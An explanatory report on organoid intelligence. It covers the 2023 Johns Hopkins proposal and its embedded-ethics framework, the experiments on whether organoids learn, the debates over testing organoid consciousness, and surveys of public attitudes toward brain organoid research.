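# Embedded ethics in the organoid intelligence programme

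## What the 2023 paper proposed

A brain organoid is a small three-dimensional culture of human brain cells, grown from stem cells, that reproduces some features of the developing brain. Laboratories have made organoids for a little over a decade, mostly to study how the brain forms and what goes wrong in disease. Organoid intelligence (OI) is a newer and more ambitious programme. Its proponents want organoids to learn, remember and eventually compute, as the living part of a machine they call a biocomputer.

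A group led from Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore named and planned the organoid intelligence programme. In *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues (2023) set out the biology, electronics and data handling that the programme would need. They also promised that ethicists would work inside the research teams and analyse problems as they came up, an arrangement called embedded ethics, and that members of the public would have a say.

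### From skin cell to electrode shell

To make a brain organoid, researchers take an ordinary body cell, typically from a skin sample, and reprogramme it into an induced pluripotent stem cell. These stem cells can turn into almost any type of cell in the body, so researchers do not need embryos. They then steer the stem cells towards becoming brain cells and grow them as small round clusters instead of a flat layer in a dish. Over some weeks, the clusters develop neurons and supporting cells, form synapses and begin to fire spontaneously. Growth factors speed this up. Smirnova and colleagues report that organoids show some myelination, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres, at ten weeks. In a fetus, myelination starts only after week 20.

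The Johns Hopkins organoids measure less than half a millimetre across and hold fewer than 100,000 cells, so each is about a three-millionth the size of a human brain. Other laboratories have grown organoids of three to five millimetres. Because organoids have no blood vessels, nutrients seep in only about 0.3 millimetres from the surface, and cells further in starve. Growth therefore stalls, at about four millimetres according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural Organoids in Research*. The OI programme aims to grow organoids of about ten million cells by pumping nutrients through microscopic channels.

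To compute with an organoid, researchers must also get signals in and out. The usual electrode chips are flat and rigid, so a spherical organoid touches them only at the bottom. The Johns Hopkins engineers built a soft shell that folds itself around the organoid, with electrodes over its surface that can both stimulate and record. In BioTechniques' *Introducing organoid intelligence*, Thomas Hartung, the 2023 paper's senior author, called it "a kind of an EEG cap for organoids", comparing it to the caps that record brain activity through the scalp.

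Training would work as a loop. A computer would deliver a pattern of electrical pulses or a dose of a neurotransmitter, record the firing that follows, and send back a signal that depends on that firing. The authors use a modest definition of learning: the organoid comes to give a particular response to a particular pattern more often, and the change lasts. The nearest precedent in 2023 was simpler. Brett Kagan of the Melbourne company Cortical Labs and his colleagues had connected a single layer of cortical neurons to a simulated game of Pong and reported that the cells changed their activity in a goal-directed way. Smirnova and colleagues knew of no comparable work that used organoids as learning systems.

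### Why anyone would compute with brain cells

The case for organoid intelligence rests mainly on efficiency. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Frontier, the most powerful supercomputer of 2022, drew 21 megawatts for what Smirnova and colleagues estimate to be a similar number of operations per second, which makes the brain roughly a million times more energy-efficient. Brains also seem to need fewer examples. People learn to tell "same" from "different" after about ten samples, whereas the paper cites a 2018 result in which ten million were not enough for a machine. AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go, trained on 160,000 games, and a person playing five hours a day would need more than 175 years to play that many. The second motive is medical. Organoids grown from the cells of people with dementia or autism might show how those conditions affect learning, and might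 let researchers test drugs for them.

The authors drew conclusions about AI from the efficiency figures that were widely held at the time. They wrote that energy use kept AI from matching people at complex tasks such as driving, and that even large companies were beginning to reach the limits of machine learning. Hollender (2023), a science writer at the paper's publisher, went further in the publicity piece *Scientists unveil plan to create biocomputers powered by human brain cells*, writing that AI's computing power paled in comparison with the brain's. As of late 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

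The energy argument does not depend on those forecasts, but it has a gap that the authors partly concede. Their figures describe a whole human brain inside a body, whereas an organoid needs an incubator, pumps, electronics and a large computing system to read its signals. Nobody had measured the power demands of a real OI device, and the paper grants that they would be very different.

### From workshop to paper

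The proposal became public at a workshop Johns Hopkins held on 22–24 February 2022. *First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community* (Morales Pantoja, Smirnova and colleagues, 2023) describes four tracks: organoids, electrophysiology, data analysis and ethics. The participants had already received an early draft of the paper. Hartung stressed embedded ethics in his opening remarks.

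Jeffrey Kahn, who directs the university's Berman Institute of Bioethics, introduced the ethics talks. His colleague Debra Mathews presented interviews with 60 patients about organoid research, which were early evidence on public views. J. Lomax Boyd, also of the Berman Institute, argued that engaging the public responsibly requires defining the science clearly, being aware of how people make moral judgements, and knowing something about how cultural beliefs relate to the research. Kahn and Boyd are the two bioethicists among the paper's 21 authors.

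The workshop produced the Baltimore Declaration, a one-page call to the scientific community to explore OI and address its ethical problems along the way. *Frontiers in Science* received the paper in August 2022 and published it on 28 February 2023, the same day the Declaration and the workshop report came out.

Five authors declared commercial interests. Hartung is an inventor on a Johns Hopkins patent for producing brain organoids, which the company AxoSim licenses, and he receives a share of the royalties. He and Lena Smirnova, the first author, both consult for AxoSim. Jens Schwamborn co-founded OrganoTherapeutics, holds shares in it, and is an inventor on the midbrain-organoid patent that it licenses from the University of Luxembourg. Alysson Muotri co-founded and part-owns TISMOO, which does genetic analysis and organoid work aimed at autism and other neurological disorders. Kagan works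 for Cortical Labs, owns shares in it and holds patents on related technology. Boyd and Kahn declared no commercial interests. The paper discloses these interests openly and none of them is improper, but some of the people whom an ethicist's objection might slow down would have a financial reason to carry on.

The publisher, Frontiers, also had a stake, though a milder one. It helped pay for the workshop, and its chief executive editor opened the event by describing how the company would promote the paper. The promotion was thorough, with an article page in Frontiers in Science (2023) that offers a version for children aged 8 to 15, a notice of an online session on the technology and its ethics in June 2023, and a set of commentaries. One, by Julian Kinderlerer, a past president of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, discusses human dignity and the rights of donors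 and organoids. The paper's editor and both of its reviewers also wrote commentaries.

### The ethics section, step by step

Smirnova and colleagues begin the section by comparing organoids with a fetal brain, which weighs about three grams at twelve weeks. Its neocortical part alone holds some three billion cells, tens of thousands of times as many as a current organoid. But they soon point out that training an organoid would mean keeping it alive for much longer and feeding it information, and that both might change how it develops.

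The authors then ask whether an organoid could be conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be one, and whether it could feel pain and, if so, suffer. Most earlier ethical writing on organoids had addressed these questions. The authors expect these worries to grow as organoids become more complex, take in signals and build up a primitive memory. They also say that nobody can check whether an organoid meets the criteria for consciousness until scientists agree on them. They add that the programme aims to recreate only functions related to learning, cognition and computing, not human consciousness.

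The paper's vocabulary makes it harder to follow. In most ethical writing, "sentience" means the capacity to feel, and a being that can feel has interests that count. In the paper's glossary, sentience in an organoid means only basic responsiveness to sensory input, such as light or heat. The glossary defines consciousness, for a hypothetical organoid, as being responsive to the environment and "aware of" it (quotation marks in the original). Without "aware of", the two definitions are nearly the same. The authors admit that their usage is open to debate.

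They then raise what they call the Greely Dilemma, after the Stanford law professor Henry Greely. Researchers use organoids partly because experiments on living human brains would be wrong. But the better an organoid imitates a brain, the more useful it is as a substitute and the more it attracts the objection it was supposed to avoid. The authors accept that people will at some point ask about the moral status of organoids, that is, whether organoids have interests that count for their own sake. Earlier writers had proposed frameworks for handling such concerns in the laboratory, but the authors doubt that these address what the public cares about. A person might object to making something human-like in a dish whatever its cognitive capacities, on religious grounds or from a secular idea of human dignity, and evidence that the organoid feels nothing would not answer that objection.

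Cell donation raises more familiar problems. An organoid carries its donor's genes and may reveal something about the donor's health. The paper raises but does not answer the questions of whether researchers must tell the donor what they learn, whether donors keep any rights over what happens to their cells after donation, and who owns the results.

The 2023 paper proposes embedded ethics, in which expert ethicists join the research and development team and address ethical issues continuously as the work evolves. Stuart McLennan and colleagues proposed the idea for AI development, and the workshop report cites them for it. Smirnova and colleagues call it "a standard approach", which seems overstated because it had been published as a proposal only a few years earlier.

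The 2023 paper summarises the issues in Box 1, an image that is missing from the plain web text but appears in the PDF. It presents the box as a preliminary framework and credits the workshop discussions for it. Morales Pantoja and colleagues report the questions that the workshop's ethics group wrote down: whether brain organoids could become conscious or sentient, and what consciousness is; whether they could feel pain, and from what stage of development; what researchers owe donors in health information and in control over uses that the consent form did not mention; and where the technical, ethical and legal boundaries of OI lie. The main text of the 2023 paper discusses consciousness, pain and donors, but not the boundaries.

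The paper acknowledges that embedded ethics has "no inherent mechanisms" for finding out what the public values or for bringing those values into the research. An ethicist can test whether an argument about moral status holds up, but has no mandate to speak for other people. However, the summary at the start of the paper and the publisher's page both describe embedded ethics as the work of teams that already include members of the public, so a reader who stops there will think that it also brings in the public's values.

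The 2023 paper proposed a three-way feedback loop between researchers, ethicists and the public. Researchers describe a specific application, ethicists analyse it using theoretical principles, and members of the public with differing moral outlooks evaluate it. The public's views then inform the next round of work by both researchers and ethicists. The paper calls for the public group to include people whom OI could especially affect and names neurodiversity advocates, which makes sense for a programme that hopes to model autism.

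The 2023 paper gives several reasons for involving the public, and they are in tension. Some concern listening to people, whose moral attitudes to OI may depend on things that ethicists overlook. Others concern the field's own prospects, since engagement should build trust, head off misunderstandings and prevent "adverse public reactions". A panel evaluating a project must be free to dislike it, but organisers who want above all to avoid a bad reaction will be tempted to treat dislike as a misunderstanding.

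The section closes by recommending agreement on a common language, research on the neural basis of consciousness, and best-practice guidelines that take account of all parties concerned. The authors knew of only one project with relevant parallels, the Brainstorm Project under Insoo Hyun at Case Western Reserve University.

### One experiment through the loop

Smirnova and colleagues don't work through an example of embedded ethics, but their plan to connect a retinal organoid, a cultured piece of developing retina, to a brain organoid would be a good one.

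The researchers would start by saying exactly what they intend to do. Cultured retinas still sense light poorly, so they would add engineered light-sensitive ion channels to the cells. They would connect a retinal organoid to a brain organoid, directly or through electrodes, then shine light on the retinal organoid to see whether a signal crosses and how the brain organoid responds. Their immediate aim is a baseline for communication between organoids. They should also say that they eventually hope for something closer to vision, because many people will react to that aim.

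If the experiment works, the brain organoid will respond to light, which would make it sentient in the paper's thin sense. That response alone would not show that it feels anything. The harder question for the ethicists would be whether weeks of patterned input could push the tissue towards a kind of organisation that does matter morally, and what the team could measure during the experiment to help answer it. They would also check the consent forms, because a donor who gave skin cells for research on eye disease may not have expected them to become part of a computing device.

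Members of the public would bring different concerns to the same plan. Someone losing their sight might welcome it as eye research but be much less keen on it as computing. Someone else might object to a dish of human tissue that responds to light in itself, even if the ethicists were sure it felt nothing. If the panel accepted the experiment for medical research but rejected it for computing, the researchers could narrow the project or ask donors for fresh consent, and the ethicists could reconsider an argument about dignity that they had set aside.

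They could also do none of these things. The text says that public views "inform" the work, but it doesn't specify what happens when researchers disagree with the panel.

### What the text leaves open

The ethics section gives the ethicists no budget and no veto over an experiment. It also sets out no reporting line, so it is unclear whether an embedded ethicist would answer to the head of the laboratory, the university or someone outside both. It does not say who picks the members of the public, whether the loop has to finish before an experiment begins, or what finding would stop one. The paper calls for research into what should follow if organoids turn out to have some of the neurobiological features that matter morally, but it does not say what a laboratory should do in the meantime.

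The 2023 paper sketches a field, and its authors call their framework preliminary, so it would be unfair to expect a full set of rules. But two documents published alongside it, written by many of the same people, ask for more. The Baltimore Declaration, which Morales Pantoja and colleagues reprint, tells researchers to watch for any possibility that organoids could develop forms of consciousness and to "mitigate and safeguard against this". The 2023 paper, by contrast, treats consciousness mostly as a subject to investigate rather than an outcome to prevent.

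The workshop report is firmer still. It calls for "clear demarcations" between the research and applications that OI should allow and those that nobody should pursue, but it does not say where they should fall. It also calls for a questionnaire on the possible harms of OI research and recommends including ethicists, or scholars trained in neuroscience and society, in every OI grant or every research team. Making this a condition of grants would have given the ethicists some standing that did not depend on a laboratory head's goodwill. The paper's ethics section includes none of these proposals.

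The Declaration's safeguard is also difficult to apply in practice, because a team trying to prevent consciousness in an organoid needs a way to tell when the organoid is approaching it. The paper mentions one candidate, the perturbational complexity index, which measures the complexity of the brain's electrical response to a brief pulse of stimulation. The authors are wary of it because proposals to use it on organoids assume full subjective experience where simple responsiveness might explain the result. They offer no alternative.

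## Theory and experiments on whether organoids could be conscious

Size is the simplest reason to doubt that today's organoids have any experience. The neocortical part of a twelve-week fetal brain has three billion cells, at least 30,000 times as many as a Johns Hopkins organoid. If the OI programme reaches its target of ten million cells per organoid, the ratio will fall to 300 to 1. The New York Times (2025) described organoids at Paola Arlotta's Harvard laboratory with as many as two million cells, which makes the ratio 1,500 to 1. The oldest had been growing for seven years.

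The number of cells is a weaker guide to consciousness than it seems. A twelve-week fetus has three billion brain cells, but most neuroscientists doubt that it is conscious, because the fibres that carry sensory signals into the cortex connect only months later. That many cells are evidently not enough by themselves. A honeybee, which some researchers think can feel, has only about a million neurons. The human cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, yet people born without one are conscious. How the cells connect and what they do together seems to matter more than how many there are, and extra size matters mainly because it leaves room for more organisation.

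### What organoids have learned

Several laboratories have tried to make neural tissue learn, with results that differ a good deal in what they show.

In a 2022 experiment, Brett Kagan's team connected a flat layer of human or rodent neurons to the game Pong. Pulses on eight electrodes beneath the neurons signalled the ball's position, and the neurons' firing moved the paddle. *Brain Organoid Computing* (Talavera and Ulmann, 2025) reports that a hit brought a tenth of a second of regular pulses at 100 per second, while a miss brought four seconds of slower pulses at random places. The team theorised that neurons adjust their activity to make their input more predictable, so they should come to avoid misses. The experiment's abstract, quoted in *Human brain organoids and their ethical issues* (Lavazza and Chinaia, 2023), reports apparent learning within five minutes that did not appear in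 control conditions. Because the feedback depended on performance, this is evidence of adaptation towards a goal. But as Undark (2025) pointed out, flat cultures are not organoids.

The closest organoid equivalent, described in UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), used mouse cells. Ash Robbins and colleagues had organoids balance a virtual pole on a moving cart. The strength of the pulses conveyed the pole's angle, and the organoid's firing pushed the cart. When the pole fell, a program sent a training signal to neurons chosen by a learning algorithm, unless the last five attempts had lasted longer on average than the last 20. Organoids trained this way reached the team's threshold for success 46% of the time, compared with 4.5% for organoids that received random training. After a 45-minute rest, the trained organoids' performance had returned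 to its starting level. The 2023 paper's definition of learning requires the change to last, so these organoids met only part of it.

The Johns Hopkins group has instead studied the mechanisms that underlie learning. Alam El Din, Moenkemoeller and colleagues (2025), in *Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks*, found that their organoids switch on genes that neurons need for lasting memories. They then stimulated one neuron in each of ten wells, which held several organoids each, using a rhythm of short bursts that researchers use to strengthen synapses. Seven wells responded, and their networks became more tightly connected immediately after each round. Over the next three hours, the networks as a whole showed no lasting change, but about 50 of more than 700 neurons (roughly 7%) did, firing steadily more or steadily less. In a recording without stimulation,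 one of 40 neurons changed this way, a sample small enough that chance could explain the difference. The organoids had no task and got no feedback, so the study shows that some of the parts needed for learning are present but doesn't show that they work together.

*Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish* (Starr, 2026) describes slower changes in organoids at the University of Tokyo. Yoshiho Ikeuchi's team put one, two or three human organoids on a chip and gave them more than two weeks to connect. Every day for the next two weeks, the researchers stimulated two sites 100 times each and used a machine-learning program to identify the stimulated site from activity elsewhere on the chip. At first the program's accuracy was no better than chance. It improved only for the networks of three, where the program used activity from an organoid that was not directly stimulated. The repeated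 stimulation had reorganised the tissue, but the experiment gave the organoids no goal to reach and no errors to correct.

*Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids* (Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier, 2025) first reported a University of Bristol experiment that *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* published in October 2026. A robot arm slid a touch sensor across Braille letters 1,300 times. Software divided each recording into eight regions and turned each region into pulses on one of the eight electrodes beneath a human organoid. Each organoid had about 10,000 neurons, according to *Computers Made of Human Brain Tissue Identify Braille Letters In Breakthrough* (Ferreira, 2026). A standard classifier then guessed the letter from the number of spikes at each electrode. It was right 61% of the time with one organoid and 83% with the combined responses of three, compared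 with 3.85% for random guessing.

Much of that success came from the encoding. When Liu and colleagues ran the classifier on the pulses alone, it scored 82%. Three organoids together therefore passed the information on more or less intact, while a single one lost some of it. When the researchers corrupted part of the data, the three-organoid system scored 68–83%, against 55–67% for the pulses alone. But they added the noise to the recorded spike counts, after the organoids had responded, so the advantage may come simply from having three readings of every letter. The organoids received no feedback, so they had no way to improve. Tianyi Liu, who led the study, told Ferreira that the aim was never to prove that organoids understand Braille.

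Even lasting, goal-directed learning would not show whether an organoid has experiences. Pole-balancing is a routine test for control software, and the "coach" in the Santa Cruz experiment was itself a program that learned, yet few people think such programs feel anything. People also pick up habits without noticing, and patients with profound amnesia are plainly conscious even though they form almost no new memories of events. Keith Hengen, a biologist who did not take part in the Santa Cruz experiment, told UC Santa Cruz that the tissue had adapted with "no sensory experience, no body to sustain, no goals to pursue".

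### The dispute over "sentience"

Kagan and his colleagues nevertheless put the word "sentience" in the title of the Pong paper. They defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which fits what the cultures did and does not require feeling. In 2023, thirty neuroscientists led by Fuat Balci objected in the same journal, *Neuron*, that sentience ordinarily means much more than this and that the data did not justify the word. Kagan's team replied that they had stated their definition and that the field lacked an agreed vocabulary for such systems.

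The team had defined "sentience", but readers tend to remember the word and forget the definition. Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova (2024), in *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence*, summarise the study as having found that neurons can learn and "exhibit sentience", without defining the term. They also write that current evidence makes consciousness in organoids unlikely, so they presumably meant the thin sense. An ethicist who read only the summary could conclude that a laboratory had already made something that can feel.

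### Testing tissue that cannot answer

Doctors usually judge consciousness by behaviour, such as whether a patient answers, follows a command or flinches. Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?* notes that an organoid cannot blink or recoil from pain, so it would fail these tests. But a fully paralysed patient who is awake may fail them too. Neuroscientists developed the perturbational complexity index partly for such patients, and Smirnova and colleagues mention it warily.

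The test works like this in people:

1. A magnetic coil against the head sends a brief pulse into the cortex.
2. Electrodes on the scalp record how activity spreads over the next fraction of a second. The researchers repeat the pulse many times so that unrelated activity averages out.
3. They turn the response into a grid of ones and zeros, with a one wherever and whenever activity differed clearly from the baseline.
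4. They run a compression algorithm on the grid and correct for the proportion of ones. The less the grid compresses, the higher the score.

If the response stays close to the coil, the grid is nearly all zeros and compresses to a very small size. If activity rises and falls together across the whole cortex, each row repeats the last, and the grid again compresses well. The score is high only when the pulse reaches many areas and each responds differently. Scores are high when people are awake or dreaming, and low in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics.

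A laboratory could carry out every step on an organoid, using an electrode instead of the coil, but the score would be harder to interpret. The threshold between high and low scores comes from people who could report whether they had been conscious, which an organoid cannot do. An organoid might score low only because the chip had too few electrodes, or high only because the tissue gives varied responses. After two weeks of stimulation, the Tokyo networks' responses became more spatially differentiated, which could well raise their score without giving anyone a reason to think that they had begun to feel.

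Similar doubts apply to research on people. Neuroscience News reports a study of standard methods such as masking, in which a second image stops a person from consciously seeing the first. Masking also disrupts the brain's ordinary processing of the image, so a brain signal that disappears along with the experience may reflect that processing rather than the experience.

Lavazza's *‘Consciousnessoids’* (2021) suggests more modest experiments, such as shining different colours on light-sensitive organoids and comparing their activity with that of infants, or joining heat-sensitive nerve endings to an organoid with motor tissue and seeing how it responds to heat. Lavazza acknowledges that a match would not confirm consciousness in tissue that does not interact with an environment.

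Even an animal's behaviour can be hard to interpret. In *When sentience becomes a moving target*, Lavazza (2026) discusses mice that Kaganovsky and colleagues engineered to grow without much of their cortex and hippocampus. Soon after birth, the team transplanted four human cortical organoids into the empty space. The mice pulled away from heat and touch much as normal mice do, but they spent less time in the centre of a darkened chamber, which researchers conventionally read as a possible sign of anxiety. Neither result shows what the animals felt. Lavazza warns that such a mouse might still be able to suffer but have lost the familiar ways of showing it.

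Organoids cannot tell us whether they are conscious, but a good theory of consciousness could specify which physical features to look for instead. *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids* (Owen, Huang and Duclos, 2023) applies three theories, two of which suggest opposite conclusions.

Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a quantity called phi. Roughly, phi measures how much of a system's cause-and-effect structure belongs to the whole and would disappear if someone cut the system at its weakest point. Phi is zero in a chain where signals only run forwards and above zero where neurons feed back on one another. Organoids contain such feedback, so the theory implies that an organoid, or some cluster of cells within it, has at least a trace of experience. Talavera and Ulmann reach a similar conclusion, but their test includes the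 ability to learn, which integrated information theory does not require. Nobody can calculate phi for 100,000 neurons, because there are far too many possible cuts to check. A laboratory therefore cannot use the theory to find out how much experience an organoid has, or whether any of it is unpleasant.

Global neuronal workspace theory, which another Scientific American article explains by comparing consciousness to a stage, holds that a signal becomes conscious when a network linking distant parts of the brain makes it available for memory, speech and decisions. An organoid that models a single region has no distant parts to link, so on this view it has no experience, however active its neurons are. Better recordings of the organoid would not resolve the disagreement, because the theories differ over what the recordings would show about consciousness. Supporters of both theories helped to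 design a large experiment on human volunteers to decide between them, but the results, published in 2025, fitted neither well. Croxford and Bayne point out that knowing whether organoids are conscious would give theorists a useful data point. But getting it would require a trustworthy test, which would probably have to come from a theory.

In November 2026 Lucia Melloni of Ruhr University Bochum and Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France, a leading advocate of the workspace theory, proposed an experimental framework for investigating whether organoids could be conscious. Weiler (2026) reports in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen* that Melloni does not think present organoids are conscious, but finds it conceivable that future ones could be and wants researchers to work out now how they would test for it. Agreement between several methods would be more convincing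 than any single score, and Long and Han (2026) write in *Brain organoids and brain disease organoids modeling* that China's 2025 national guidelines require such cross-checking. However, if all the methods were calibrated on people who can talk, they could all be wrong about organoids in the same way.

### Deciding what to do without a test

The Greely dilemma, that better models attract more objections, would be less troubling if researchers could improve an organoid's useful features without adding those that matter morally. They probably can for some work, since a toxicity test needs working synapses but not circuits for pain. This may be harder for computing. Nothing in the learning experiments so far required the tissue to feel, but David Haussler, one of the leaders of the Santa Cruz study, told UC Santa Cruz that lasting learning will probably take more sophisticated organoids, perhaps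 with several of the brain regions that animals use to learn. If so, OI researchers will have reason to make organoids more brain-like. Haussler added that replacing computers with lab-grown brain tissue, which is not the team's goal, would raise serious ethical issues, especially if the tissue were human.

Greely asks "at what point do we have to treat it like a human brain". Answering that requires a criterion for moral status, and the most common one is the capacity to suffer. In the news article *Tiny 'brains' grown in the lab could become conscious and feel pain*, Boyd, one of the two bioethicists on the 2023 paper, argues that an organoid with the neural architecture to represent pain could feel it without an outside signal, much as people feel phantom pain. If Boyd is right, the lack of a body is not much reassurance, and researchers should look for particular circuits instead of counting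 cells or scoring performance on tasks.

Kreitmair, in *Consciousness and the Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Research*, argues that it is a mistake to scale protection to how conscious an organoid is, as others propose. One reason to agree is that a very simple mind in constant pain seems to have a stronger claim to protection than a richer one that is not suffering.

In a 2022 position paper that Lavazza and Chinaia quote at length, Insoo Hyun and colleagues saw no need for added rules. They argued that neural organoids lacked mature circuitry and had no systematic sensory input or motor output, so concerns about consciousness were "currently unsupported". They also argued that growing blood vessels in organoids, or transplanting organoids into animals, did not automatically call for extra regulation. Most of the 21 organoid researchers whom Lavazza and Chinaia interviewed were similarly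 unworried.

Lavazza and Chinaia replied that science was already outpacing this judgement. Six days before the position paper came out on 18 October 2022, one team had reported human organoids that wired themselves into rats' brains and could drive reward-seeking behaviour, and Kagan's team had published the Pong result. The timing is weak evidence in the case of the rats, because the group almost certainly knew about that work. Sergiu Pașca, the senior author of the rat study, signed the position paper, as did Greely, and the paper explicitly discusses transplants. The reply is stronger against the argument about inputs and outputs, since Pong and pole-balancing set-ups supply both in a simple form and the OI programme aims to improve them. The argument from immature circuitry still holds for the organoids in these experiments, but it will weaken if the programme succeeds.

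Wood, Wang and colleagues, in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, call it premature to dismiss the concern. Uncertainty is a reason for care. Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues discuss a precautionary principle under which researchers should treat an organoid as conscious if they cannot be certain whether it is and might harm it by assuming that it is not. Applied strictly, this principle would cover every organoid, because nobody can be certain about any of them, and it would delay research on dementia and autism to protect tissue that very probably feels nothing.

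A more proportionate approach is to keep checking. For the mice with human grafts, Lavazza recommends repeated welfare assessments and more cautious criteria for stopping the experiment as the tissue matures. A laboratory that keeps organoids alive for months could similarly test them at fixed ages and decide beforehand which findings would pause the work. Obvious candidates would be sustained signalling between several brain regions and circuits that process pain. This would take little effort while organoids remain as simple as they are now, and the laboratory would not have to decide first which theory of consciousness is right.

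## What surveys and interviews show about public views

The founders of organoid intelligence suspected that many people's objections would have little to do with whether an organoid can feel. They had little evidence beyond 60 interviews described at their 2022 workshop. In those interviews, which Bollinger and colleagues published in 2021, American patients and parents of patients broadly supported organoid research. Their support for brain organoids was more conditional, partly because they worried that the organoids might become conscious. Patients have more reason than most people to want medical research to succeed, so their views are a poor guide to what the public thinks of organoid computing.

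*Human brain organoids and stakeholders' attitudes* (Inarimori, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) reviews this study and 12 others from the United States, Europe and East Asia. All 13 found broad but qualified support. The evidence is thinner than that number suggests because several studies involved fewer than 30 people, and two Japanese papers with 326 respondents each probably draw on the same survey. The review lists no study devoted to computing.

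### Whose thoughts would an organoid have?

John Evans, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, thinks bioethicists and the public start from different ideas of what a human being is. Bioethicists usually tie moral status to capacities such as consciousness. In *The Public's Ethical Issues with Brain Organoid Research and Application*, Evans (2022) argues that Americans more often think of humans as made in the image of God, or as anyone born to a human. On either view, acquiring more capacities would not give an organoid the status of a person.

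Many people feel that tissue stays connected to the person it came from. In preliminary results from Evans's national survey, 41% of respondents agreed, after reading a description of organoids, that people should regard an organoid as an extension of its cell donor, and 28% disagreed. Evans also asked whether an organoid that could think might have its donor's thoughts; 38% agreed, 27% disagreed and 35% took neither side. Agreeing with this commits respondents to little, because they were asked to suppose that the organoid could think, and the question says only "might". But *Japanese attitudes toward human brain organoid research* reports a similar belief in a very different culture, where some respondents thought that organoids inherit the donor's psychological traits or are a kind of clone.

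Scientists can correct the claim about thoughts, but Evans doubts that they can correct the sense that tissue keeps something of its donor, which is closer to a moral view than to a mistake about biology.

### Support and unease in the same people

*U.S. public attitudes about human brain organoids* (Cate, Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more detailed survey from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. A nationally representative sample of 2,030 US adults answered it online in September 2025.

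Respondents first read a short description explaining that scientists can turn a person's cells into brain tissue, which grows outside the body and measures half an inch or less. It mentioned transplants into animals such as mice, and the hope of treating autism, schizophrenia and Alzheimer's. Only the last sentence concerned computing, describing research into how to link organoids to computers to make the computers faster and more energy efficient. The description did not mention risks or consciousness.

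The table gives some of the answers as percentages. "Agree" includes people who only somewhat agreed.

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| I support research that involves brain organoids | 58.7 | 20.3 | 20.9 |
| I support federal funding for it | 48.5 | 22.2 | 29.3 |
| Creating them is wrong regardless of the benefits | 31.1 | 27.0 | 41.9 |
| Given the benefits, not creating them would be irresponsible | 38.4 | 30.1 | 31.5 |
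| Humanity should not have the power to create them | 33.3 | 28.3 | 38.5 |
| Their use will "cross boundaries that should never be crossed" | 43.1 | 26.8 | 30.1 |

About a third of respondents agreed or strongly agreed, and another 24.9% only somewhat agreed, so support for the research is weaker than it appears in the first row.

Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. The share of people who thought organoids would cross a forbidden boundary was twice the share who opposed the research, so at least 22% of the sample held that view without opposing the research. Some of them may accept laboratory work but fear what comes after it. That explanation works less well for the 10% or more of respondents who said it was wrong to create organoids at all but did not oppose the research, since nobody can study organoids without creating them.

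The 43.1% does not measure views on biocomputers alone, because the description mentioned mice with human brain tissue before computers. Evans's early results suggested that mixing human and animal tissue in the brain troubles people more than any abilities the animal might gain. Cate and colleagues' summary gives no separate figure for computing.

Support for the research was 72.7% among Democrats, 57.6% among independents and 44.5% among Republicans. Atheists and agnostics were the most supportive religious group, at 77.7%. Catholics were also above the national average, at 65.1%, while other Christians were well below it, at 48.3%. Support was 80.5% among people with great trust in science as an institution and 36.0% among those with little trust. This last result is partly circular, because the measure of trust includes believing that science and technology benefit society.

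In an earlier US survey of 964 people, which Inarimori and colleagues include in their review, opposition was also associated with conservative politics and religiosity. The pattern therefore seems reliable, but Villanueva worked on both surveys, so a repeat by a different group would be more convincing.

Evans warned that public unrest is most likely if people see the ethics of organoids as the work of a few unrepresentative scholars. The Wisconsin respondents seem less suspicious of experts than this warning suggests. Ninety per cent rated the bioethics commissions of professional associations as important to the future of organoids, about the same share as for university scientists. By contrast, 57.2% rated religious organisations as unimportant. But people can want bioethicists involved without sharing or knowing their values.

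### Does the prospect of consciousness put people off?

Lomax Boyd, the bioethicist who works inside the Johns Hopkins team, has surveyed the public specifically about biocomputers. A nationally representative sample of more than 1,200 people watched a video explaining the research, produced by Boyd, a former documentary maker, and then gave their views on organoids joined to computer hardware. Boyd and colleagues published the results in *Scientific Reports* in March 2026, and Civic Science Fellows' *Bridging the Gaps Between Cutting-Edge Neuroscience, Ethics, and the Public* (2026) describes them.

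Boyd found that the more consciousness respondents attributed to biocomputers, the more they supported the research and the more they thought its benefits outweighed the ethical risks. Boyd's explanation is that some people take consciousness as a sign that the device resembles a human brain closely enough to be medically useful. The finding contradicts what bioethicists have often assumed, that people who think organoids might be conscious will want the research to stop.

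The strongest opponents believed in an absolute divide between humans and everything else. They thought an organoid could never be conscious, and that even admitting the possibility would weaken a distinction they regarded as almost sacred. Boyd's team calls this belief a "foundational distinction". Evans used the same term in 2022 and listed the boundary between organism and machine, which biocomputers are designed to cross, among the common Western examples.

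Civic Science Fellows report a correlation between believing that a biocomputer is conscious and supporting the research. Boyd's team compared people who held different beliefs, so the result does not show that persuading someone that a biocomputer is conscious would make them more supportive. Enthusiasm for the research could instead lead people to overestimate what the technology can do. Or a third factor, such as belief in a gap between humans and everything else, could make people less likely both to see a biocomputer as conscious and to support the research.

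Evans's later work makes this last explanation more plausible. According to Inarimori and colleagues, Evans's 2024 book *Disembodied Brains* draws on 35 interviews and a US survey of 2,095 people that included short invented scenarios. Support for organoid research was correlated with people's views about nature, but not with how conscious they were told to assume the organoid was. If the assumed level of consciousness makes no difference, the correlation Boyd found probably reflects the kind of person who readily attributes consciousness.

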